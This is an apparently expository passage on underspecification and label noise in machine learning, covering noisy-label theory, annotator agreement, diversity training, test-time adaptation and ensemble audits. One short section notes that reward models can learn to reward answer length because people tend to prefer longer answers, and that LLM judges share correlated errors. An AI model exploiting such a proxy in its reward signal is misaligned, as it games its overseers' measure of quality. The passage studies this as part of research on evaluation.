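The second experiment used satellite photographs from five parts of the world, each labelled with what it showed. Sanyal and colleagues chose the training photographs so that 90 per cent followed a fixed pairing of region and label, such as one kind of building for one region. They also gave each training label a 50 per cent chance of being wrong. With five classes, the right label was still the most common if the errors were spread evenly over the other four. The shifted test used photographs taken later. The researchers fine-tuned about 400 networks of five standard types, varying the width, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights.

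| Training labels | Did the networks fit every label? | Relation between held-out and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Positive |
| Half wrong | Yes | Negative |
| Half wrong | No | Positive, but weaker than with correct labels |

The last row covers networks whose training was stopped early, that were narrower, or that had a stronger penalty on large weights. It suggests that memorising the wrong labels caused the reversal, since these networks' labels were just as noisy. The comparison is imperfect because stopping early and using a narrower network can affect accuracy under shift in other ways.

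When Sanyal and colleagues kept the label noise but removed the planted pairing of region and label, the correlation between the two accuracies was close to zero. The pairing without label noise did not reverse the relation either, so the reversal in this experiment required both. Their explanation is that networks learn easy spurious features first and neglect the more complicated features that determine the label. The neglected features then serve as nuisance features, which the network can use to memorise wrong labels.

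Their theorem makes the role of nuisance features precise for a linear classifier. It assumes that the shift leaves the signal features alone and adds an independent random amount to each nuisance feature, with a spread of at most $\sigma$. (Strictly, $\sigma$ also limits how often extreme values occur.) Suppose the classifier uses $r$ nuisance features, with weights between $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$ in size, and gives no input a total above $c$. Let $a$ be the average amount by which the shift moves those features against their weights, with larger weights counting for more. If $c$ is less than $r\,a\,w_{\min}$, then an input that the classifier labelled "yes" before the shift becomes a "no" with probability at least

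$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{r\,\big(a\,w_{\min}-c/r\big)^2}{2\sigma^2w_{\max}^2}\right).$$

Many small dependencies on irrelevant features can together outweigh the signal. For example, if the weights are 0.1, the highest total is 1, the average push is 0.25 and the spread is 0.5, the theorem guarantees that at least 22 per cent of "yes" answers will change with 50 irrelevant features, and at least 99 per cent with 100.

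This formula doesn't include label noise. Sanyal and colleagues address it in a separate result about the smallest-weight linear model that fits all the noisy labels, for data with a single signal feature. They show that memorising can force at least one nuisance weight to be large. But the theorem requires *every* nuisance weight in use to have some minimum size, so this result isn't quite enough to meet its condition, and their evidence for the link comes from simulations.

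In the simulations, one of 300 features carried the signal and 20 per cent of the training labels were wrong. As the training set grew, the classifier used more nuisance features and gave them larger weights. Its held-out accuracy rose, but its accuracy under shift fell because a larger training set with the same noise rate has more wrong labels to memorise. With correct labels, both accuracies rose. A stronger penalty on the weights improved both accuracies, but classifiers trained on larger noisy datasets still did worse under shift than those trained on smaller ones.

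In these simulations, the researchers chose the shift to hurt each trained classifier, moving every nuisance feature against the sign of its weight. As they rotated the shift until it was nearly perpendicular to the weights, the usual positive relation gradually returned. The theorem also assumes a shift that works against the classifier. The satellite experiment is more informative here, because the later photographs were not chosen to hurt any particular network.

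Both image experiments are highly artificial. A 50 per cent error rate is far above the roughly 12 per cent that Volkov and colleagues found in ImageNet's validation labels, and the researchers introduced the colours and the pairing of regions with labels themselves. Human errors also tend to follow patterns, so a network may learn the pattern instead of memorising each error. The experiments show that random label noise can make the held-out score misleading, but not that this is common in real datasets. Sanyal and colleagues leave open which kinds of noise and which training methods strengthen or weaken the effect.

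### Correcting the loss and stopping early

If the engineer knows the noise rate, a *loss correction* can cancel the effect of random noise on average. Write $\ell(z)$ for the loss when the total $z$ is measured against the recorded label, and replace it with

$$\tilde\ell(z)=\frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(z)-\eta\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\eta}.$$

The subtracted term compensates for the chance that the label is wrong, so the expected value of $\tilde\ell$ over the noise equals the loss on the correct label. In the four-example problem with 10 per cent of labels flipped, the corrected logistic loss equals the loss on the clean labels, so training again finds a perfect classifier.

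The correction requires the right value of $\eta$, and an estimate from the lowest disagreement rate is too high if the model class doesn't contain the truth. It also doesn't stop a flexible network from memorising. For the logistic loss with $\eta=0.1$, the corrected loss is $\ell(z)-0.125z$, which falls without limit as $z$ grows. A network that can set the score of each training example separately can therefore keep lowering this loss by becoming more confident in every recorded label, right or wrong.

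*Early stopping* addresses memorisation by ending training before the network has fitted every label. This relies on the network learning patterns shared by many examples before it memorises individual exceptions. A large enough held-out set can show the engineer when to stop, even if its own labels contain random errors. Early stopping does not help with Long and Servedio's four examples, where the linear classifier goes wrong without memorising anything.

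## Training on labels whose errors follow a pattern

Early stopping helps with errors that a network has to memorise one at a time, but it helps much less when annotators repeat the same mistake, as with the deer in tall grass.

When label errors follow a pattern, a network can learn to predict either the animal in the photograph or the word an annotator would write down. Suppose a tenth of the photographs show deer in tall grass, annotators label 60 per cent of these "horse", and every other label is correct. A model that always names the right animal agrees with 94 per cent of the labels. A model that says "horse" for every deer in tall grass, and is right otherwise, agrees with 96 per cent, although it is wrong about a tenth of the photographs. If the same annotators labelled the held-out set, an engineer who goes by the score will choose the second model.

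When labels are wrong at random less than half the time, the correct label is also the most likely recorded label, so learning to predict either one leads to the same classifier.

### One set of labels, several explanations

Write $p(x)$ for the true probability that the label of input $x$ is positive, and $\rho(x)$ for the probability that an annotator gets the label of that input wrong. A positive label appears when the truth is positive and the annotator is right, or when the truth is negative and the annotator is wrong. The probability of seeing a positive label is therefore

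$$\tilde p(x)=(1-\rho(x))\,p(x)+\rho(x)\,(1-p(x)).$$

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derive a more general version, in which positives and negatives can have different error rates. (They write $\eta(x)$ for $p(x)$.)

The dataset contains information only about $\tilde p(x)$. If 80 per cent of the labels for some kind of photograph say "deer", all of these explanations fit:

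| True probability of "deer" | Annotators' error rate | Labels that say "deer" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 90% | 12.5% | 80% |
| 80% | 0% | 80% |
| 12.5% | 90% | 80% |
| 0% | 80% | 80% |

The animal is certainly a deer in the first row and certainly not one in the last. A million more labels from the same annotators would make the estimate of 80 per cent more precise, but every row predicts that figure, so neither the extra labels nor a held-out set labelled by those annotators can distinguish between the rows. In Parikh's classification, this is a structural cause of equally good models, which persists as data accumulate.

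Patterned noise is also harder to describe. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) notes that with $K$ classes, class-dependent noise takes $K^2$ constants to describe, while patterned noise takes $K^2$ functions of the input. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, class-dependent noise needs one table of 100 numbers, and patterned noise needs a different table for every possible image.

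To choose between the rows, the engineer has to assume something about the errors or collect another kind of data.

### Error rates below one half

If annotators are right more than half the time on every input, we can rule out the last two rows of the table. The true probability of "deer" must then be between 80 and 100 per cent, so the labels determine the yes-or-no answer, though not the exact probability.

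Menon and colleagues proved that if, for every input, the error rate is below one half and doesn't depend on which label is correct, then the Bayes classifier for the noisy labels is also the Bayes classifier for the true ones. A method that approaches the best possible accuracy on the noisy labels therefore also approaches the best possible accuracy on the true ones, though perhaps slowly. If the highest error rate is $\rho_{\max}$, the shortfall from the best possible accuracy can be up to $1/(1-2\rho_{\max})$ times as large on the true labels as on the noisy ones. With a maximum of 40 per cent, a model one percentage point below the best on the noisy labels could be five points below the best on the true ones.

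The guarantee holds only if the model class is flexible. With only two models to choose from, the clerks' errors on badly handwritten forms made the worse model look better, even though no error rate exceeded one half.

It also covers only the cut-off at 50 per cent. Suppose the clinic wants to test everyone whose chance of flu is above some other threshold $t$. Menon and colleagues show that $p(x)>t$ exactly when

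$$\tilde p(x)>t+\rho(x)(1-2t).$$

At $t=0.5$ the last term is zero. At $t=0.1$, the right cut-off for the recorded labels is 10 per cent on forms without errors and 34 per cent on forms that clerks get wrong 30 per cent of the time, so the clinic has to know the error rates. Ranking patients by their recorded probabilities can also put them in the wrong order. A patient with a 90 per cent chance of flu and a form with a 40 per cent error rate gets a recorded probability of 58 per cent, which puts her below a patient with a 70 per cent chance and an error-free form. The order stays correct if the error rate depends only on how uncertain the true label is and is highest for the most uncertain patients.

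The assumption is false for the deer in tall grass, and for the pine trees, shrews and streetcars whose most common label was wrong when Wei and colleagues had CIFAR-100 relabelled. The result can also fail when error rates stay below one half but differ between the classes. If 70 per cent of some blurred photographs show deer and the rest show horses, and annotators mislabel 40 per cent of the deer but none of the horses, only 42 per cent of the photographs are labelled "deer".

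*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) measures the damage from such errors with a quantity called *relative signal strength*. For a yes-or-no question, it is the distance of $\tilde p(x)$ from one half divided by the distance of $p(x)$ from one half, and it is zero wherever the noisy and true Bayes classifiers disagree. If up to 5 per cent of inputs may have zero signal, no method that learns only from the noisy labels can guarantee to come within 2.5 percentage points of the best true accuracy, however much data it has. The simplest method, which ignores the noise and minimises the number of errors on the noisy labels, comes within 5 points given enough data, provided its model class contains the best classifier for those labels.

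Zhu and colleagues conclude that ignoring the noise is nearly optimal, but their theorem is about the worst case for learners that have only noisy labels. They also trained a linear classifier, with no correction for noise, on features that a network had learned without labels, and report the best results to date on the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected. Part of this success may come from the features, since a linear classifier on fixed features is much less able to memorise wrong labels than a whole network.

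### Inputs whose true class is certain

An *anchor point* is an input that certainly belongs to one class, such as a clear photograph of a deer. At an anchor point $p(x)=1$, so the formula reduces to $\tilde p(x)=1-\rho(x)$. If 20 per cent of the labels for such photographs are "horse", the annotators' error rate on them is 20 per cent.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) turned this into a procedure for neural networks in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. They train a network on the noisy labels and find the photograph to which it gives the highest probability of the label "deer". The probabilities it gives each label for that photograph serve as the error rates for all deer, and a loss correction can then use them. Nobody has to check any labels, but the procedure needs at least one anchor point per class, a network that accurately estimates the probabilities of the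 noisy labels, and errors that depend only on the true class.

If the clearest photograph is only 90 per cent certain to be a deer and the real error rate is 20 per cent, 74 per cent of its labels will be "deer" and the procedure will estimate the error rate at 26 per cent. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the error that includes this bias as a term that more data can't remove. They also criticise relying on one input, because networks often estimate probabilities badly and a single bad estimate can distort a whole column of the table.

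Their alternative is to use a classifier to pick out a group of examples very likely to carry the label "deer", then count how often each label occurs in the group. A larger group reduces the sampling error but includes less certain examples. In their experiments on standard datasets of digits and letters, the group had to include at least 1 per cent of the examples set aside for counting. The error of the estimates kept falling as the data grew, while that of the single-input method levelled off.

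Neither method corrects the labels of deer in tall grass. Anchor points are by definition easy cases, which annotators tend to label correctly. If annotators mislabel 2 per cent of deer in the open and 60 per cent in tall grass, both methods will estimate an error rate of about 2 per cent, and a correction of that size leaves the mislabelled deer in tall grass labelled "horse". De Juan and colleagues assume that errors depend only on the class, and cite earlier work in which this assumption was useful even when errors varied between images. The assumption may be useful for average accuracy, but it does not help with the images that annotators find misleading.

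*Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) makes a different assumption, that each image has a part that determines the true class and a part that contributes to the mistakes. It shows that the error rates become identifiable if the method can recover the second part. The animal and the grass in such images fit this description well. The two parts would be much harder to separate if people mistook certain deer for horses because of the deer's shape.

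### Several annotators

A second and third opinion on each photograph provide information that single labels lack, namely how often annotators agree. Take a group of similar photographs, some of deer and some of horses, on which all annotators have the same error rates and make their errors independently. Liu (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, gives two situations that are impossible to tell apart with two labels per photograph. Extending his figures to a third label separates them:

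| | 70% deer; annotators mislabel 20% of deer and 20% of horses | 80% deer; annotators mislabel 24% of deer and 7% of horses |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator says "deer" | 62% | 62% |
| Two annotators both say "deer" | 46% | 46% |
| Two annotators both say "horse" | 22% | 22% |
| Three annotators all say "deer" | 36.1% | 34.8% |

Liu proved that three independent, informative labels are necessary and sufficient to identify the error rates, except that the class names may be swapped. A group with 30 per cent deer and annotators who are wrong 80 per cent of the time would produce the same figures as the first column, so the engineer still has to assume that annotators are usually right. The group would also have to contain about 12,000 photographs for the two columns to differ by three standard errors on the last row.

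When each photograph has only one label, some methods borrow the labels of the two most similar photographs and treat all three as labels for the same photograph. This requires the three photographs to belong to the same true class. Liu cites tests in which this held for more than 99 per cent of images when similarity was measured by a network trained on clean labels, but often for only around 80 per cent when the network was trained on noisy ones.

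The assumption most likely to fail is that annotators' errors are independent. Suppose three annotators give the same wrong labels to the same fifth of the photographs and make no other mistakes. They always agree, so a method that assumes independent errors will conclude that they make none. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves a related result for images that carry several labels, showing that three noisy labels are no longer enough to estimate the error rates when they aren't independent given the true label.

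Shared errors can reverse an answer even if the engineer knows exactly how accurate each annotator is. Say that two annotators who are right 70 per cent of the time answer "deer", one who is right 80 per cent of the time answers "horse", and both animals are equally common. If all three work independently, the odds on "deer" are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}\approx1.4,$$

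so "deer" is the better answer. If the first two always give the same answer, they amount to one opinion, the odds fall to about 0.6, and "horse" is better. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a similar reversal for three language models that label data, two of which share much of their training data and their prompt templates.

### A small clean sample

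The most direct remedy is to get correct labels for some of the examples. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) used a small set of trusted labels to estimate how often each class is mislabeled as each other class, then used those estimates to correct the training on a much larger untrusted set. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, extend the idea to errors that vary with the input. Their main example is chest X-rays, where software extracts most labels from patients' records and expert radiologists check a few.

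They keep the noisy label of every X-ray that the experts check, so they can see what kinds of images the software gets wrong. Let $\rho_+(x)$ be the chance that a true positive gets a negative label and $\rho_-(x)$ the chance of the opposite error. If the two add up to less than one, the true probability is at least one half exactly when

$$\tilde p(x)\ge\frac12+\frac{\rho_-(x)-\rho_+(x)}{2}.$$

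For the photographs in tall grass, with "deer" as the positive label, $\rho_+$ is 0.6 and $\rho_-$ is zero, so the right cut-off is 20 per cent instead of 50. Annotators say "deer" for 40 per cent of the deer and none of the horses, so this cut-off classifies both animals correctly, even though most of the labels for the deer are wrong.

The method estimates $\tilde p(x)$ from the large dataset and the error rates from the small one. Because estimates from a small sample are rough, it relabels only the images well away from the cut-off. For the rest, it either sends the most informative ones to experts or assigns provisional labels that preserve the uncertainty. Zhu, Zhang and Ren report that the method improved pneumonia diagnosis over existing methods.

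A clean sample helps only with the kinds of input it includes. If experts check 1,000 random photographs and 1 per cent of them show deer in tall grass, the estimated error rate for those deer is based on ten photographs and has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. If the experts check only deer in the open, they learn nothing about the labels of deer in grass. Zhu, Zhang and Ren allow the clean sample to have a different mix of images from the noisy one, but both must cover the same range. The experts must also avoid the mistake they are checking for. A radiologist looking at the same blurred X-ray may repeat the error in the record, and then the hospital would need other evidence, such as a later scan.

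### The same noise rate, different behaviour

In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) found that whether patterned noise is worse than random noise depends on what one measures. They studied *out-of-distribution detection*, in which a classifier should flag images unlike anything it was trained on instead of assigning them to a familiar class.

For each of six sets of real noisy labels, most of them from the human relabelling of CIFAR, the researchers made two artificial versions with the same share of errors. One spread the errors uniformly over all images, and the other reproduced how often people confused each pair of classes but ignored the individual image. They trained three kinds of network on the real noisy labels, the artificial versions and the clean labels, with three seeds each. Saving every run both early and at the end gave 396 classifiers.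 They then tested 20 detection methods on each classifier, using correct labels throughout.

At a fixed noise rate, classification accuracy was similar for all three types of noise, with no type reliably better than another. Detection differed. The usual measure is the probability that a method rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so 50 per cent is chance. These are the best results of two methods on CIFAR-10 when about 17 per cent of the training labels were wrong:

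| Training labels | Energy score | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.3% | 94.5% |
| Human errors | 89.9% | 88.8% |
| Artificial, class-dependent | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| Artificial, uniform | 77.9% | 90.5% |

The energy score is calculated from the network's raw scores for the classes. Like most of the methods, it was least affected by human errors and most affected by uniform ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that uniform errors make a network less confident about everything, whereas errors concentrated on certain images leave it confident about the others. A network that is less confident about familiar images is harder to use to detect unfamiliar ones. GRAM, which measures unusual activity inside the network, did not follow this pattern. On a collection of clothing photographs, the energy score also did no better with real errors than with uniform ones.

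An engineer who compared only the accuracies would have missed these differences. They also suggest that patterned noise does not always do more harm, though only for the task of flagging unfamiliar images. A network can do this task well and still misclassify images, for example by labeling a deer as a horse.

Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, found cases with the opposite result. They degraded images step by step, for instance by lowering the contrast until a dog resembled a black cat, and had a pool of classifiers label the results, so the errors had a known, visible cause. On some of these labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, failed in ways that did not occur at similar noise rates when the errors came from unreliable classifiers. Both methods treat examples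 that a network fits easily as probably correct, which may be why they fail on mistakes that are easy to learn. The share of wrong labels, often the only figure a paper gives, isn't enough to predict either result.

### Preferences and weaker teachers

Developers of language models often train on people's judgments. A *reward model* learns to score answers by training on pairs in which a person has marked the better answer. If people tend to prefer the longer answer regardless of content, a reward model can learn to reward length, and this will raise its measured accuracy on held-out comparisons made by similar people.

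*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) showed that reward models can also be underspecified. Reward models with similar accuracy on held-out comparisons gave very different scores when developers used them to train a language model or select its answers, because the new answers no longer resembled those in the comparisons. Combining several reward models helped, and it helped more when they came from different pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed. The combination still made the errors that all the models shared, as one would expect if those errors came from their common training data.

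The labeller may also be a weaker model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models were generally more accurate than their teachers, but usually less accurate than when trained on correct labels. They had therefore corrected some of the teacher's errors and copied others. Agreement with the teacher's labels can't show which student corrected the most errors. If the teacher is right about 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions, a student that copies every answer agrees with it 100 per cent of the time. A student that corrects half of the teacher's mistakes and makes no new ones is right 90 per cent of the time but agrees with only 90 per cent of the labels.

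By 2026, researchers were examining whole panels of language models that grade answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that such judges share pretraining data, model families and later training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement between independent judges would be. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the effect for a panel of nine. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges gives

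$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2.$$

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1 per cent, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of the errors on these items were answers of "contradiction" when the reference label was something else. Some of the reference labels may be wrong, as many were for the photographs that every classifier in Guo's study misclassified, and in that case the judges are more independent than these results suggest. If the labels are correct, adding a tenth judge of the same kind would raise the panel's equivalent number of independent votes only from 2.18 to 2.21.

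## Ways to tell equally scoring models apart

Held-out scores alone give no basis for choosing between two models that score the same. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One model classifies them by animal and another by background, and both label every held-out photograph correctly. The data would be the same whether a user wanted to sort the photographs by animal or by background, so a rule that uses only those data would choose the same model in both cases and be wrong in one. A single labelled photograph of a cow in a desert would show which model the user needs.

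Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) that held-out performance can't guide the choice of a model for new conditions without further assumptions. They accept that it may still be a useful rule of thumb, because real data have some structure. The linear relationships that Miller and colleagues found between held-out accuracy and accuracy on shifted data support this. But anyone who relies on such a relationship assumes it will hold for the next shift, and it can't separate models with the same held-out score. To choose between those models, an engineer has to add information or make an assumption.

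### New tests

An engineer can build a stress test for a required behaviour from inputs on which models with and without that behaviour would give different answers. The clinic with the mask box, for example, wants a rule that also works where nobody hands out masks. The mask and the symptoms point to the same answer for most of its patients, so their forms are little help in finding out which one a rule uses. The useful test cases are flu patients without masks and masked patients without flu.

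The clinic can also make test cases by clearing the mask box on old forms. This doesn't change who had flu, so the clinic can reuse the old labels, and a rule based on symptoms should give the same answers as before.

Once engineers use a stress test to choose a model, it becomes another score on which models can tie or do well by chance. Suppose 50 models would each get 70 per cent right over an unlimited number of stress-test cases, and their errors are independent. On a test with 100 cases, the best of them will score about 80 per cent by luck alone. On a second test that played no part in the choice, that model would score about 70 per cent.

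A second test from the same source won't separate models that really do tie on the first. Teney and colleagues compared models on Camelyon17 tissue images from two hospitals that had supplied no training data. The models that did best on one hospital's images were typically not the best on the other's. A model may therefore score well under one shift by accident and still fail under another.

Labels from the hospital that will use the model are a better guide. When the researchers set aside 1 per cent of the second hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, the models' accuracy on these correlated at 0.9987 with their accuracy at that hospital. For a model with 80 per cent accuracy, an estimate from a sample that size has a standard error of a little over one percentage point, even if the images are independent. The sample can therefore identify the better of two models when their accuracies differ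 widely, as many of these did, but not when they are nearly equal.

### Training models to differ

Testing can identify a good model only if one of the candidates is good, and retraining may never produce one. Teney and colleagues show this with collages of four small pictures: a handwritten 0 or 1, a house number 0 or 1, a pullover or coat, and a car or truck. In the training data all four pictures match the label, so a model could use any of them. In each of four tests, only one picture still matches the label, and the other three are chosen at random. An ordinary network learned only the easiest feature, the handwritten digit, so it scored 99.8 per cent on that test and about 50 per cent, or chance, on the others.

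To find the other features, the researchers train several networks together and penalise them for using the same ones. A model's *input gradient* lists how much its output changes when each pixel changes slightly. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the input gradients of two models for the same image, the penalty is

$$\cos^2(g_1,g_2)=\frac{(g_1\cdot g_2)^2}{|g_1|^2\,|g_2|^2}.$$

It is 1 when the gradients are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the second case, tiny random changes to the image affect the two outputs independently.

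Networks can satisfy this penalty in a useless way, by each depending on a few isolated pixels of their own. A second penalty discourages this by penalising the part of each gradient that points outside the directions in which natural images vary. Those directions are learned from unlabelled images, which should include the kinds the model will be used on.

The full method trained eight networks with both penalties, let each specialise further, and combined the most useful features of the best ones. Its best accuracies on the four tests averaged 85.4 per cent, compared with 62.5 for ordinary training and 85.5 for networks trained on data like each test. With only the first penalty, this average was no more than 71.9, even with 1,024 networks. To get any of these averages, somebody has to pick the best network for each test using that test's labels.

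In the Camelyon17 experiment, which is closer to practice, Teney and colleagues kept a trained network fixed and retrained only its final layer. Ordinary retraining gave about 68 per cent accuracy at the second hospital, with almost no difference between seeds. With the penalties, the final layers' accuracies spread above and below that figure, and the best of 12 reached 82.5 per cent on average after the finishing steps. The fixed network had evidently learned features that would help at the second hospital, but ordinary training of the final layer did not use them, and changing only that layer's seed would not have revealed them.

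Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, makes models differ in their answers instead of their gradients. It trains one network with several *heads*, which are separate final layers that each give their own answer, and it needs unlabelled inputs from the new conditions. Training minimises

$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D(p_i\,\|\,p).$$

Here $L(f_i)$ is the loss of head $i$ on the labelled training data. The *mutual information* $I(f_i,f_j)$ measures how well one head's answers on the unlabelled inputs predict another's. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p_i$, the distribution of head $i$'s answers on those inputs, and $p$, the distribution the engineer expects. It stops a head from giving every new input the same answer. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the mutual information and the divergence count relative to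 the loss.

Rewarding disagreement could produce a head that reverses another head's answers on the new inputs but relies on the same features. Penalizing mutual information avoids this. Suppose two heads each answer "cow" for half of the new photographs. Their mutual information is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, whether they always agree or always disagree. It is zero when they agree on half of the photographs that the first head calls "cow" and half of the rest, because neither head's answer then helps to predict the other's.

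The engineer then labels a few inputs, usually 16, on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that gets the most right. In one experiment a single label was enough. People can also inspect which part of an image each head uses. This requires no new labels, but someone has to know which part should matter.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird photographs. In the training set, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, DivDis was right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 34.8 per cent for an ordinary pair of networks. Labelling new photographs to choose between the ordinary pair raised accuracy only to 36.0 per cent, so most of DivDis's gain came from diversity. On Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4 per cent at an unfamiliar hospital, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best of five other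 methods that used unlabelled images.

DivDis did less well on photographs of celebrities. Its accuracy on the worst group was 55 per cent, whereas a method called JTT reached 81 per cent when the people tuning it knew which group each photograph belonged to. When they tuned both methods by average accuracy instead, JTT fell to 41 per cent and DivDis stayed at 55.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train models one after another in a method called D-BAT. The first model is ordinary. The second also has to fit the training labels, but it pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs from elsewhere. If the two models give "yes" probabilities of $p_1$ and $p_2$, the penalty for that input is

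$$-\log\big[p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big].$$

The loss that penalizes agreement is 1.71 if both models assign a class 90 per cent probability, and 0.20 if one assigns it 90 per cent and the other 10. The user can then average the models, which gives an uncertain answer wherever they conflict, or choose one using some labels from the new task.

Pagliardini and colleagues assume that some model is the best possible on both the training data and the new data. That assumption fails under structural conflict, as in the mask box example, and under patterned label errors, as in the example of the deer in tall grass. In both cases the better model fits the training labels less well, so a method that requires the best fit will reject it. Diversity training can remedy underspecification, but only if a good model is among those that fit about equally well.

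### Adapting without labels

Underspecification can also arise after a model goes into use. In *test-time adaptation*, a model adjusts some of its weights to the unlabelled inputs it receives, usually by making its predictions more confident. It does this by lowering the *entropy* of the predicted probabilities, $-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, which is zero when one class has probability 1.

Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran an existing method of this kind with five seeds on blurred ImageNet photographs. The final entropies were almost identical, but the accuracies were not:

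| Seed | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 1 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 2 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 3 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
| 4 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

Choosing the run with the lowest entropy would have given the second-worst accuracy.

Their remedy is to adapt several copies of the adjustable weights at once, using different settings and a penalty that keeps the copies different from one another, and to average the predictions. This improved accuracy by 1 to 4 per cent across three difficult settings. Much of the gain may come from the averaging, because when inputs arrived one at a time, just keeping several copies improved one type of network by 2.23 per cent, and the full method's gain in that setting was 2 to 3 per cent.

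The method averages the copies rather than choosing one, so it needs no labels. It assumes that the average is better than a typical copy. This is plausible for blurred photographs, where the copies' mistakes can partly cancel out, but less so when the copies amount to contradictory explanations, which was D'Amour's objection to averaging.

### Knowledge from experts

Sometimes experts know how a model should behave, and engineers can build this knowledge into the training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* calls for such methods, which steer a pipeline towards the inductive biases an application needs. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tried this in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, using the records of 85,432 American men treated for prostate cancer. Their models combined many decision trees to predict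 whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment.

Without constraints, predicted survival went up and down as tumour stage increased, even with 68,345 patients in the training data. If everything else stayed the same, a doctor would expect it only to fall. The team surveyed five clinicians, discussed the results with its own specialist, and chose nine features for which a higher value should never raise the predicted chance of survival. These included age, tumour stage and the level of a blood marker called PSA. The team then trained the models under that restriction.

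The restriction did not measurably reduce performance. Both versions had an AUC of 0.77, which is the probability that a model rates a random survivor above a random patient who died. The researchers also drew 300 training sets at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. The constrained models did better with 100 or 200 patients, and the two kinds performed about equally well with more. The average gap between their predictions shrank as the training sets grew, but levelled off above zero.

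One would expect this from an underspecified pipeline, because if many models fit equally well, ruling out the implausible ones leaves others with the same score. The result depends on the knowledge being correct. Performance fell when the team imposed constraints that contradicted clinical experience. A clear loss of held-out accuracy would therefore be a reason to recheck the experts' belief, but it wouldn't prove them wrong, because structural conflict or patterned label errors can also lower measured accuracy when a constraint is correct.

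Vallon and colleagues tested both versions on patients from the same database. They showed that a model can behave as clinicians expect without losing accuracy on those patients, but they did not show that it will predict better at another hospital. Their study is also a single case study, and the constraints cover only nine of the 23 features.

The team also asked six clinicians to compare the two versions. For each of 216 patients, a clinician saw which features had most influenced each model's prediction and chose the more convincing explanation, without knowing how the models differed. Clinicians were more likely to choose the constrained model when the two explanations were further apart, with each additional unit of distance raising the odds by about a third (p = 0.031). Experts may thus be able to choose between equally scoring models by examining their explanations, at least when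 the models differ a lot. The evidence is limited because only one clinician judged each patient.

### Agreement between models

An engineer who can't choose between models can keep several of them. An *ensemble* averages their predictions, and a system that *abstains* passes a case to a person when the prediction looks unreliable. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* combines the two in an audit for yes-or-no questions. If $f_k(x)$ is the probability of "yes" from model $k$, $\bar f(x)$ is the average over the models, and $v_1,\dots,v_S$ are slightly altered copies of the input, the consistency score is

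$$c(x)=\left|\bar f(x)-\tfrac12\right|-\frac{1}{MS}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\big|f_k(x)-f_k(v_j)\big|.$$

The score is the distance of the models' average prediction from 50 per cent, minus the average amount their predictions move when the input changes slightly. Suppose three models give a patient probabilities of 90, 80 and 70 per cent, and small changes to the input move each prediction by 5 points on average. The average prediction is 80 per cent, so the score is $0.30-0.05=0.25$. If it is below a chosen threshold, the case goes to an expert.

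In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned copies of BERT with different seeds to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and kept 100 whose error rates were within three points of the best. They then measured the share of wrong predictions that the audit failed to send to an expert:

| Models in the ensemble | Wrong predictions the audit missed |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 40% |
| 3 | about 25% |
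| 100 | about 15% |

An ensemble of ten models achieved most of the improvement. Without an audit, the full ensemble was wrong on about 17 per cent of the sentence pairs, so in the last row roughly 2.6 per cent of all pairs would get a wrong answer that nobody checks.

The audit requires a lot of expert work. The researchers let it divert a share of cases up to the ensemble's error rate plus 15 percentage points, which in this experiment is nearly a third of the pairs. They call the extra diversions moderate, but many clinics couldn't have a specialist review a third of their patients. The figures also assume that the expert is always right.

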